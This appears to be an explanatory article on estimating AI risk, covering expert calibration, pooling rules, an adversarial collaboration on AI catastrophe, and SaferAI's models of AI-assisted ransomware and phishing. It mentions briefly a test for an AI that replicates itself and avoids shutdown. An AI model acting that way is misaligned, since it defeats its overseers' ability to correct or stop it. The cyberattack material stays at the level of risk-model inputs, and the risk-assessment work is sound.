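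Cooke uses seed questions to find experts who are already calibrated, not to train them, because a decision-maker needs good answers from the current elicitation. He mentions only anecdotal evidence that training helps experts recognise which questions they know less about.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI risk?

Large elicitations on AI risk have chosen and judged experts in other ways. Saeri and colleagues required participants in their Delphi study to have at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. Neither criterion shows whether a person's probabilities are reliable.

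In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues compared each expert's estimates for SaferAI's ransomware model with those of the rest of the panel. They checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the consensus, and they state that this does not measure calibration against the truth. The comparison can still help find mistakes. For example, one expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower. But the consensus can be wrong, and Cooke (2025) found in *Wisdom or Madness* that agreement among experts does not predict how well a panel performs.

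*Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019) describes a system that scores security experts with the classical model before using their judgements of attack probabilities. One of its seed questions is how many new types of ransomware appeared over the last year. Incident counts like this are close to the harms that AI risk models are meant to estimate, and new counts appear regularly, but they depend on how many attacks are reported as well as how many occur. If a new law requires companies to disclose attacks, the count may double while the number of attacks stays the same, and the expert who scores best might simply know more about the law.

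Benchmark results are the easiest seeds to produce. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper on using language models for risk estimation, lists Cybench, BountyBench and CyberGym as benchmarks of hacking skill. An analyst could ask experts to predict a new model's score on each before the developer publishes it, and have the answers within weeks. But one unexpectedly strong model could beat the forecasts on all three at once, which is the problem Calleo describes. If the surprises on any two benchmarks have a correlation of at least 0.5, Calleo's formula implies that even 1,000 benchmark questions carry less information than eight independent ones. Predicting scores also tests knowledge of AI progress, and an expert who knows a great deal about that may know very little about criminals.

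The results of uplift trials would be closest to the inputs that the risk models require. Before a trial ends, experts could predict how many participants will complete an attack step with AI and how many without it. They answer almost the same question for the risk model, but about criminals instead of volunteers. But such trials are slow and expensive, and several results from the same trial would all reflect anything unusual about its participants or its AI model.

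Studies usually use about ten seed questions, and a panel on AI-assisted ransomware could probably reach that number by combining all three kinds. Spreading the questions over different skills, countries and periods would keep one surprise from determining everyone's score. Calleo recommends recording each question's skill, country and period when writing it, and publishing the effective number of seeds alongside the actual number.

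Seed questions on subjects far from an expert's field are poor substitutes for questions within it, though they would be easier to find. In 1988, Cooke, Mendel and Thijs found that experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict their performance on questions from their own field.

### Does the skill carry over to rare harms?

The best evidence that calibration on test questions might carry over to questions about catastrophes comes from a study of whether calibration is a lasting trait. Cooke and colleagues took 49 studies and randomly shuffled the answers to each question among the members of the panel, creating artificial experts with no consistent skill. If the original differences between experts had been due to luck or mood, the real panels would have looked like the shuffled ones. They did not, and the probability of such a result by luck alone was at most about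 one in a million. People who gave good ranges on some questions tended to give good ranges on others, so someone who habitually makes ranges too narrow may well do the same when the subject is a catastrophe.

Other results suggest that this trait explains only a small part of the errors. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found that experts differed less from one another than questions did, and concluded that screening experts with seed questions may bring little benefit. For a 2018 panel on melting ice sheets, Nane and Cooke calculated that differences between questions explained 55% of the variation in where the true values fell, while differences between experts explained less than 2%. Both findings are compatible with the shuffling test, because real differences between experts can be small compared with the errors the whole panel shares.

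Psychologists have also questioned what the seed questions measure. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, describe a dispute between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe, who argue that these questions mostly test skill at expressing uncertainty. A person who knows little about the subject but is careful about ranges could then outscore an overconfident authority, with no reason to expect that person to do better on the question that matters. Cooke replied that the weights are supposed to reflect calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration on the seed questions should not carry over to the question that matters.

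Cooke's reply is more convincing for ordinary model inputs than for rare harms. Next year's success rate for phishing emails resembles last year's, so an expert's record in estimating last year's rate is relevant to their forecast for next year. Rae and Alexander conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special weight only where people understand the local causes well, and that every form of expertise is weakest where there is little relevant history and the causes are obscure. A loss of control over an AI system fits that description. The shuffling test used only questions whose answers could be looked up, so it can't show what happens when there is no such answer.

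Calibration is also hard to measure when the probabilities are very small. The classical model checks whether 5% of true values fall below an expert's lowest figure, but an estimate of catastrophic risk may depend on whether the yearly probability is 1% or 0.1%. Suppose one expert gives each of ten independent disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.1% chance. The first expert's estimates imply about a 90% chance that none will happen, and the second's imply about a 99% chance. The most likely outcome is therefore that none happens, which would barely help anyone decide between the two experts.

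Seed questions are more useful for identifying experts to distrust than for confirming that an expert can judge the risk of catastrophe. If an expert's 90% ranges miss six of ten recent incident counts, a regulator has good reason to doubt that expert's range for a disaster. If they miss only one, the regulator has learned that the expert can judge incident counts, but still needs to examine the reasoning behind the disaster estimate.

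## How should several experts' estimates be combined?

Even experts who do well on seed questions usually give different answers. A risk model needs one value or one distribution for each input, so the analyst has to merge the answers with a mathematical rule, a step called pooling.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal when the event is rare. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and another gives it 25%. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report these figures in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* as the starting medians of a sceptical and a concerned group in a 2023 study. Averaging the two probabilities gives 12.6%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.8%.

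### Averaging probabilities or averaging odds

The simplest rule is the arithmetic mean. With probabilities $p_i$ and weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the pooled probability is:

$$p=\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,p_i$$

With equal weights, 0.1% and 25% give 12.6%.

The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. An event's odds are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the rule multiplies the experts' odds together and takes the $n$th root:

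$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

Here the odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 3. Their product is 1 to 2,997, and its square root is about 1 to 55, or a probability of 1.8%. The arithmetic mean of the same two probabilities is seven times as high.

The rule uses odds because taking the geometric mean of the probabilities gives 1.6% for a catastrophe and 86.6% for no catastrophe, which don't add up to 100%.

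The highest estimate dominates the arithmetic mean. If one of two experts says 25%, the mean can't fall below 12.5%, however low the other goes. The geometric mean is far more sensitive to very small numbers, and a single answer of zero makes it zero. One sceptic in the 2023 study first estimated 0.0000001%. Combining that with 25% gives 12.5% by the arithmetic mean and 0.002% by the geometric mean of odds. Few people can tell whether they think a risk is one in a million or one in a billion, and a sceptic in the same study had to correct a typo. A few mistyped zeros could change the geometric mean many times over.

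The arithmetic mean is suitable when the analyst thinks one of the two experts has the right theory of AI risk but has no idea which. Each theory then has a 50% chance of being right, so the overall probability of catastrophe is the average of the two estimates. The geometric mean is suitable when the experts have read the same evidence but weighed it differently. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends logarithmic pooling, a rule of this kind, for that case.

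The geometric rule also gives the same result whether the experts update on new evidence before or after pooling. If a discovery triples everyone's odds of catastrophe, the geometric rule gives 5.2% in either order, while the arithmetic mean gives 25% when updating comes first and 30% when pooling comes first. This mismatch, which statisticians often count against the arithmetic mean, appears only if the analyst keeps the weights equal. The concerned expert thought the discovery more likely than the sceptic did, so the analyst should also raise the weight on the concerned expert's theory. With that correction, the arithmetic mean gives 30% in both orders.

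The median, the middle answer, is the usual choice in large surveys. It limits the effect of outliers, as in the starfish example, but when a panel splits into camps, the median can be a probability that nobody gave. At the start of the 2023 study, all 11 sceptics gave 3% or less and all 11 concerned participants gave 4% or more, so the median of the whole group was 3.5%. The arithmetic mean was 14.5%.

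### When the experts know different things

Suppose two ransomware investigators each give an 80% chance that a gang will attack a certain hospital. If they have read the same report, 80% is a sensible pooled answer. But if one has intercepted messages and the other has found the gang's software on the hospital's network, the two findings together justify more than 80%. Extremising allows for this by moving the pooled probability $p$ away from 50%:

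$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{a},\qquad a>1$$

With $a=2$, 80% becomes 94%. Forecasters can choose $a$ by checking which value would have worked best on past questions, but there are none for AI catastrophes.

Extremising can also move the combined estimate in the wrong direction. Lohn considers two experts who put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If their evidence is independent, he combines their estimates into 4.2%, which is lower than either because both experts think a catastrophe is unlikely. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of 17.4%, and extremising it with $a=2$ gives Lohn's 4.2%.

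This calculation assumes that both experts started at 50% before seeing any evidence. More generally, when two experts share a starting point and have independent evidence, the pooled odds are the product of their odds divided by the starting odds. If both had started at 1% and separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the combined estimate would be 81%. For a rare event, the analyst must therefore know where the experts started before deciding whether to move the estimate up or down. People who study AI catastrophes mostly read the same papers and have no agreed starting point, so there is little basis for extremising their estimates.

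### Combining ranges

When experts estimate a quantity, the analyst has to pool whole distributions. One way is to average the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. An easier way is to average their quantiles, so the mean of the experts' 5% values becomes the pooled 5% value, and likewise for the median and the 95% value. Anyone who averages the ends of the experts' ranges is doing this, often without realising there is an alternative.

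Cooke and colleagues illustrate the danger of averaging quantiles with an example in which two experts give 90% ranges of 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. If these are billions of dollars of ransomware damage, averaging the quantiles gives a range of $5 billion to $6 billion. This is as narrow as either expert's range and overlaps neither, so both experts would call it wrong. Averaging the probabilities gives a distribution that stretches from $0 to $11 billion and preserves the disagreement. Quantile averaging is reasonable only if the experts' errors scatter around a common centre and mostly cancel.

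Averaging experts' quantiles often produces poorly calibrated distributions. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compares 33 professional studies and shows that averaged quantiles failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of them. Well-calibrated distributions would have failed in one or two.

Averaging the distributions also helps when the analyst wants only a best guess. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their pooled distribution was close to 200. Across 570 such predictions, the errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from taking the median of the equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as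 large as those from the performance-weighted pool. The second ratio means that performance weighting reduced error by 39%, not by 65% as Cooke and colleagues state.

### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weighting takes an arithmetic mean that gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions. This assumes their skill carries over to the question of interest. Equal weighting doesn't need that assumption, but it gives the worst-calibrated expert as much weight as the best.

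Colson and Cooke found that performance weights scored better in 32 of the 33 studies, but on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which gave them an advantage. A fairer test would use the real question, but its answer rarely becomes known, so researchers use cross-validation, setting the weights on some of the seed questions and scoring the pool on the others. Cooke (2013) notes in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* that several authors attempted this after a database of past studies was published in 2008.

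The decision analyst Robert Clemen first raised the problem. By Colson and Cooke's account, he left out one seed question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine. That is weak evidence, since a fair coin gives at least nine heads in 14 tosses about one time in five. Lin and Cheng then found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

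Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If an expert got one question badly wrong, leaving it out raises that expert's score, and therefore their weight, just when the pool has to predict that question. Colson and Cooke also point to large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and published ones.

In their own test, they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions, scored the pool on the rest, and averaged the results over the possible splits. The score was calibration multiplied by information, as in Cooke's classical model. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies. Performance weights did better in 42 of them, and their score was typically 1.63 times as high.

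Performance weighting's advantage in the combined score came entirely from narrower ranges. Equal weights did better on calibration alone, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. The combined score also favours performance weighting, because that method tries to maximise it. With ten seed questions, each test uses only two, too few to reveal much about poor calibration. An analyst who mainly fears missing a very bad outcome could reasonably read the same results as a case for equal weights.

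The distance between the pooled median and the truth is a more neutral measure, because the classical model doesn't reward it. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of the older studies by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million predictions. There were so many predictions because the analysis reused the same few dozen studies in every possible split, but the result still favours performance weights. Most of this evidence comes from Cooke himself and his collaborators.

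The benefit also depends on having at least one good expert. In the 49 studies, the combined score was 2.1 times as high when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high when it was below. For an input such as the success rate of phishing emails, it seems worth asking ten seed questions and using the weights if an expert does well on them. But doing well on seed questions is too little evidence that someone can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe to justify giving that person nearly all the weight.

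### An attempt to close a 250-fold gap

Pooling is unnecessary if the experts can be brought to agree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out what evidence would change their minds.

The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, and the other two were domain experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, suggested some of its members. The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

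Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued on an online forum and held one-on-one video calls in which each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Rosenberg and colleagues report these results:

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
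| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited policy responses to AI, at a time when governments and the public were reacting to the release of GPT-4. Pooling the two medians by the geometric mean of odds gives 1.8% before the project and 1.7% after it, while the arithmetic mean falls from 12.6% to 10.1%. Two months of discussion therefore changed the pooled estimate much less than switching between the two methods would have.

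Rosenberg and colleagues think misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of the disagreement, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. A reader disputed this in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The concerned group began its summary of its own case with the claim that "non-extinction requires many things to go right", which the reader said the sceptics' version left out. That is a serious omission, because someone who thinks survival requires many successes will start from a much higher estimate of the risk than someone who thinks extinction requires many failures.

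Different expectations for the next few years explained little of the gap. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions that might change people's minds and would mostly resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would find an AI that could replicate itself and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap by 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The institute points out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that settles the matter, because if one existed they would probably disagree less already.

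Much more of the disagreement concerned the long term. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (the medians were 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When the organisers asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimates were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. This almost eliminated a 250-fold disagreement, though the new question covered a different period and different harms. Broadening the definition alone did not have this effect. The sceptics still gave a 1% chance, and the concerned 32%, that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100.

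The groups also had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which drove many less intelligent species extinct, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. Another commenter suggested that this difference in trust might come from the positions themselves, because someone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point out that nothing like it has happened before.

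The study can't show how far apart AI experts are in general, because the organisers chose people who disagreed. It also can't show which group is right.

### When to keep the estimates apart

Pooling works best when the experts share a theory and differ in how they apply it. If three experts estimate the success rate of phishing emails at 3%, 5% and 6%, some of their errors probably cancel, and adding a fourth expert is likely to help. When experts hold different theories, adding another mostly moves the pooled estimate toward that expert's side. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited equal numbers from each camp. If three-quarters of the panel had been sceptics, weighting the two starting medians by group size would have given 6.3% instead of 12.6%, even with no new information about AI.

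In that situation, an analyst should first report each group's estimate separately, with its reasons, and check whether the decision depends on which group is right. Some safeguards may be cheap enough to justify even if the risk is only 0.1%, in which case nobody needs a pooled estimate. One sceptic in the study thought the policy response should be the same for a 1% chance that 60% of humanity dies as for a 25% chance. But if a regulator will accept a risk of up to 5%, the sceptics' estimate and the geometric mean are within the limit, while the concerned group's estimate and the arithmetic mean exceed it. A regulator who sees only the pooled figure won't know that the decision depended on the analyst's choice of formula.

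Lohn also objects that a single probability doesn't separate the strength of the evidence from how much the experts don't know. He would ask about the two separately.

If a calculation requires one number, the arithmetic mean with explicit weights on the theories is the easiest to defend. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them, and they can be updated on new evidence. Suppose METR has a 10% chance of finding a self-replicating AI by 2030 under the sceptics' theory and a 50% chance under the concerned group's (both figures are invented). If METR finds one, equal weights should shift to 17% on the sceptics' theory and 83% on the concerned group's. The pooled risk would then rise from 12.6% to about 21%, even if neither group changed its own estimate. If 2030 passes without such a finding, the pooled risk should fall to 9%.

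## How does a formal model of an AI risk arrive at a number?

In the method that SaferAI published in December 2025, no expert has to estimate the total risk. Experts estimate its parts, and the model multiplies them together. Murray and colleagues set out six steps in their methodology paper:

1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk.
2. Break each scenario into risk factors.
3. Estimate each factor without AI, which gives the baseline.
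4. Choose risk indicators, such as benchmarks, that measure what an AI system can do.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI system at a given level on the indicator.
6. Combine the answers into a distribution of the total damage.

The method is meant to work for all the systemic risks in the EU's Code of Practice, but SaferAI has tested it mainly on cyberattacks. For these, the total is the product of the four factors from the earlier ransomware example:

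$$\text{yearly damage}=\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

### A worked example

Suppose 50 criminal groups each attack ten companies a year (all the inputs in this example are invented). The group gets into the company's network in 40% of attacks, gains administrator rights in 25% of those, and encrypts the files in 30% of the attacks that get that far. An attack needs all three steps to succeed, so its chance of success is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3%. The 500 attacks lead to 15 successes, and at $10 million each the damage is $150 million a year.

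Now suppose an AI system helps the groups gain administrator rights, raising their chance of doing so from 25% to 35%. The overall chance of success becomes 4.2%, the groups succeed 21 times, and the damage rises to $210 million, an uplift of $60 million.

An equal increase at the first step, from 40% to 50%, would have raised the damage to only $187.5 million, because attackers fail less often at that step. SaferAI therefore looks for bottlenecks, the steps at which most attacks fail.

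The second and third probabilities are conditional, so they apply only to groups that have completed the previous step. A group that has broken into a network is probably more skilled than the average group, so it is also more likely to complete the next step. An expert who thinks of an average group at every step will make the total too low.

### Choosing the scenarios and the steps

SaferAI describes each kind of cyberattack by its actor, target and method. Its initial taxonomies allow 560 combinations. Four cybersecurity experts helped the team drop unrealistic combinations (such as hobbyists attacking power grids), near-duplicates, and those in which the team expected AI to make little difference.

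Nine scenarios remained, ranging from an amateur using phishing emails to get into a company's inbox and change the bank details on an invoice, to a leading state's best cyber unit stealing missile designs. Within two pairs of scenarios, the main difference is the size of the target: ransomware against small and large companies, and sabotage of small and large electricity networks. These pairs are meant to test whether AI lets attackers move up to better-defended victims.

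The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It has 14 categories called tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others). SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. Some tactics can succeed in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent techniques and needs only one to work, the chance of success is:

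$$P=1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

Suppose an attacker has two techniques, which have independent chances of success of 30% and 20%. If the attacker tries both and needs only one to work, the chance of a successful attack is 44%. If the attacker needs both to work, the chance is 6%. If the attacker can try only one and picks each half the time, it is 25%. The same two estimates can therefore give very different results depending on how the analyst combines them.

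The team decided against modelling every route through a particular company's network because no single network is typical, there is little data at that level of detail, and experts would face far too many questions. But the simpler model makes each question harder. An attacker may move between machines several times in one attack, and the expert has to account for all of those moves in a single probability for lateral movement.

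### Estimating the baseline

For the baseline, SaferAI used reports from police forces, government agencies, security companies and the press. Most of the figures covered the previous two or three years, before criminals used AI widely. The records are patchy because victims often hide attacks. Criminals also rarely talk about their failures, and researchers can't work out a success rate without knowing how many attacks failed.

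One specialist reviewed each baseline model. Murray and colleagues tested whether such a review would catch mistakes by falsifying three of the 12 probabilities in a model, along with the reasons for them, and sending it to one of their reviewers. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and smaller errors would be harder to spot. In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues also warn that reviewers may anchor on the finished model.

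### From a benchmark score to a probability

The team considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench has 40 exercises from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people had reported to companies for a reward.

Experts then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system is to complete this step of the attack, given the hardest task that the system can solve. "Can solve" means succeeding more than nine times out of ten, and the experts assume that the system also solves every easier task. They make this estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from benchmark performance to the chance of success.

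Even a single scenario takes experts a lot of work. The model of ransomware against small companies has ten risk factors, so each expert must give 50 best guesses, each with a range and reasons, and then reconsider them in a second round. To reduce this work, SaferAI doesn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time without AI.

The answers go into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. Arrows run from the benchmark scores to the risk factors, and from each attack step to the next. If $s_i$ means that step $i$ succeeds and $B$ is the benchmark level, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is:

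$$P(\text{success}\mid B)=P(s_1\mid B)\prod_{i=2}^{n}P(s_i\mid s_{i-1},B)$$

Each step depends only on the one before it because an attack that has reached step three must already have passed steps one and two. In the worked example, changing $B$ from "no AI" to a higher level replaces 25% with 35%, and the network recalculates the total. When a developer releases a new AI system, an analyst can enter its scores without consulting the experts again.

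Entering the scores is complicated because AI systems don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the o3 model. It had found five of the flaws, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty out of 47. The team added up these ranks and got 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the team treated Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. Codex had solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones, so the experts' estimates describe a rather different system from the one that took the test.

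The human panel's version has a further problem. Those experts saw only five BountyBench tasks, and the 14th wasn't among them, so Murray and colleagues substituted another task, which they rank 13th in their text but 16th in their list of tasks. If the list is correct, the substitute was too hard to qualify under their own rule.

### From ranges to a distribution of damage

SaferAI fits a curve to each expert's best guess and range. For a probability it uses a beta distribution, which always stays between 0 and 1 and can lean to either side. For a count or an amount of money it uses a PERT distribution, which is a beta distribution stretched to run from a minimum $a$ to a maximum $b$. The expert's best guess $m$ is the peak of the curve, and the average is:

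$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose the curve for damage per attack runs from $2 million to $48 million and peaks at $10 million, which makes the average $15 million. In the worked example without AI, the yearly damage then becomes $225 million instead of $150 million, even though the best guesses are the same. An expert who accepts that some attacks could be very costly therefore raises the total just by raising the top of the range.

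The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. The computer picks one expert at random and draws one value from each of that expert's curves. It multiplies the values to get a total for yearly damage, then repeats this many times. The totals form a distribution. Every expert has the same chance of being picked, so this distribution is an equally weighted average of the experts' distributions.

Using one expert at a time keeps each person's answers together. Suppose one expert gives each of three attack steps a 20% chance and another gives each step 40%. The first expert's answers imply that 0.8% of attacks succeed and the second's imply 6.4%, for an average of 3.6%. If the computer picked an expert at random for each step, the average would fall to 2.7%, and the simulation would understate how much the two experts disagree.

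The distribution describes the experts' uncertainty about the average year and leaves out chance variation from year to year. If successful attacks average 15 a year, chance alone would put the count between about 9 and 22 in most years, and a single attack could cost many times more than the average one. The model can therefore support a claim such as "we are 90% confident that the expected yearly damage is above $1 billion", but it would need further work to support "there is a 10% chance that next year's damage will exceed $1 billion", though the methodology paper's abstract promises such claims. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method probably underestimates the total when rare, enormous losses are possible, and recommend modelling those separately.

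### The pilot study of March 2025

SaferAI had first tried linking benchmarks to risk on a single attack step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked experts to consider a criminal group that has used targeted phishing emails against a large US company, and to estimate how likely the group is to create and deploy working malware. The experts received a baseline of 25%, which professional forecasters in another study had given as the chance without AI.

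The team invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered all the questions. It then excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The elicitation took place in a two-hour online workshop, with 15 minutes for each of five Cybench tasks, including discussion.

The experts estimated that the AI systems of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%. For a system that could solve the hardest tasks in Cybench, Murray and colleagues report a range of 40–65%. But the five experts' final answers for the hardest task in the study were 38%, 38%, 70%, 70% and 75%, all outside that range.

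The split matched the two discussion groups the team had assigned the experts to. Group A, which gave the three high answers, argued that many criminal groups have limited technical skills and would gain a lot from such a capable system. Group B thought competition exercises were too tidy to show much about real malware, which requires solving many connected problems at once. It also thought that using an AI system well is itself a rare skill. Group A's answers imply that AI nearly triples the chance of success, while Group B's imply an increase of about half. In a full model, the expected damage would differ by the same proportion.

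Some of this gap may come from the workshop's format. The groups talked separately, so neither had to answer the other's argument. On the fourth task, one member of Group A raised their estimate from 40% to 55% after the discussion, while the other two ended at 60%. Some participants also said that seeing the tasks in order of difficulty inclined them to raise their estimate each time. A joint discussion at the end would have been an easy way to find out how much of the disagreement was real.

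The question specified what the AI system could do, so the experts' disagreement was about what solving exercises implies for crime. Another benchmark of similar exercises would not settle that. Murray and colleagues recommend tests closer to the harm, such as uplift studies.

### What the nine models found

SaferAI approached 43 experts to recruit nine for its human panel. The panel covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against companies with 75 to 250 employees, so the uplift estimates for the other eight came from language models.

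The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI system became more capable. Part of the difference is mathematical, since a probability can't exceed 100% but the number of attackers has no such limit. The benchmarks are also less relevant to the quantities. Some experts pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and an AI system that writes better code doesn't remove that barrier. Many also found it hard to infer from hacking exercises whether AI would help criminals negotiate a ransom.

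The experts also varied in what Murray and colleagues call coherence with the consensus, the correlation between the width of an expert's ranges and their distance from the rest of the panel. It ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38. An expert at the low end gave ranges hardly any wider when far from the group than when agreeing with it. This matters because the simulation uses every expert's stated range without adjustment.

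In seven of the nine scenarios, the modeled expected damage was higher with the AI systems of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest in the amateur phishing scenario. The result is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because SaferAI chose scenarios in which it expected AI to help the attackers.

The two exceptions were espionage by an elite state unit and ransomware against large companies, where the expected damage fell. One explanation was that the language models predicted AI tools would sometimes mislead or hinder skilled attackers. The other was that some baseline ranges had a long upper tail, and the language models often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ones. In the worked example, replacing the curve from $2 million to $48 million with a symmetrical one around $10 million would cut the average from $15 million to $10 million, and the total by a third,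 even if the best guess stayed the same. Part of the apparent benefit of AI in these scenarios could therefore be an artifact of how the estimators expressed their uncertainty.

SaferAI also calculated how much each factor contributed to the change in damage. Because the factors multiply, it did this with logarithms. If factor $i$ grows by a multiple $g_i$, its share of the total increase is:

$$\text{share}_i=\frac{\ln g_i}{\sum_j \ln g_j}$$

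For example, suppose AI multiplies the number of gangs by 1.2, the number of attempts by each gang by 1.5, and the chance of success by 1.5. The damage becomes 2.7 times as large, and the factors' shares of the increase are 18%, 41% and 41%. When some factors fall, SaferAI divides by the sum of the absolute values instead. No factor dominated across the nine models, but the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. The language models' reasons included the risk of attracting the police and a lack of the necessary infrastructure.

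Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but they think the models can help with comparisons, such as which defences to strengthen first. Comparisons avoid some errors. If the baseline has twice as many gangs as it should, the estimated damage will be double what it should be, both with and without AI, but the ratio between the two estimates will still be right. The error from the narrower ranges doesn't cancel because it affects only the estimates with AI, so for the eight scenarios without a human panel, even the direction of a small change is uncertain.

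### Can observed losses test the models?

The results for "current" AI describe systems as of autumn 2025. For Cybench, SaferAI used the score of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved 55% of the 37 tasks that Anthropic ran. For BountyBench, it used Codex's score of 12.5%, noting that this probably understated the best systems of the time because nobody had added newer models to the public leaderboard. Cybench scores had risen quickly, as OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved only 12.5% of the tasks in May 2024. Scores from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the systems that attackers can use now, and anyone applying the risk models today should enter newer results. SaferAI also calculated the damage for a system that solves every task in both benchmarks, but its risk models cannot represent a more capable system than that.

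The models can be tested by comparing the predicted damage with actual losses, but SaferAI had not yet done this when it published them. The comparison is difficult partly because losses vary widely for reasons unrelated to AI. Among the sources that Murray and colleagues cite, the analysis company Chainalysis reported that ransomware payments passed $1 billion in 2023 and then fell by 36% in 2024. The security company Check Point reported a 126% rise in ransomware attacks in the first quarter of 2025. An AI effect of 40%, as in the worked example, could easily go unnoticed among changes this large.

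The models are also narrower in scope than the published totals. The scenario with human estimates covers gangs of about ten people who break into small companies through flaws in their public web applications. It assumes that all of these gangs use AI, that no safeguard restricts what the AI will do for them, and that defenders don't improve. If losses stayed flat, that could mean the experts overestimated how much AI helps, but also that criminals were slow to adopt it, that developers' safeguards worked, or that companies used AI to fix their own flaws.

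A tenfold rise would be easy to detect, so observed losses could still rule out the most extreme predictions. For smaller effects, testing individual inputs with uplift studies would be more useful, for example by measuring how often volunteers gain administrator rights on a test network. Murray and colleagues would prefer such studies to benchmark scores, but point out that nobody could run a realistic one for attacks by elite state units.

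### Using bands instead of precise numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) ask for less precision in their probabilistic risk assessment for AI. According to Murray and colleagues, their method starts from an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge and what it is able to access, and traces how each hazard could lead to harm. The assessor then places each scenario on a matrix with ten levels, using bands of likelihood and severity that span orders of magnitude. The suggested formula for likelihood has only three parts:

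$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{capability exists})\times P(\text{misuse}\mid\text{capability})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{misuse})$$

Multiplying invented values of 50%, 10% and 4% gives 0.2%. If one band ran from 0.1% to 1%, the assessor could be wrong by a factor of two on any one input and still choose the right band, although an input that was twice too high would put the correct result at 0.1%, on the band's lower edge.

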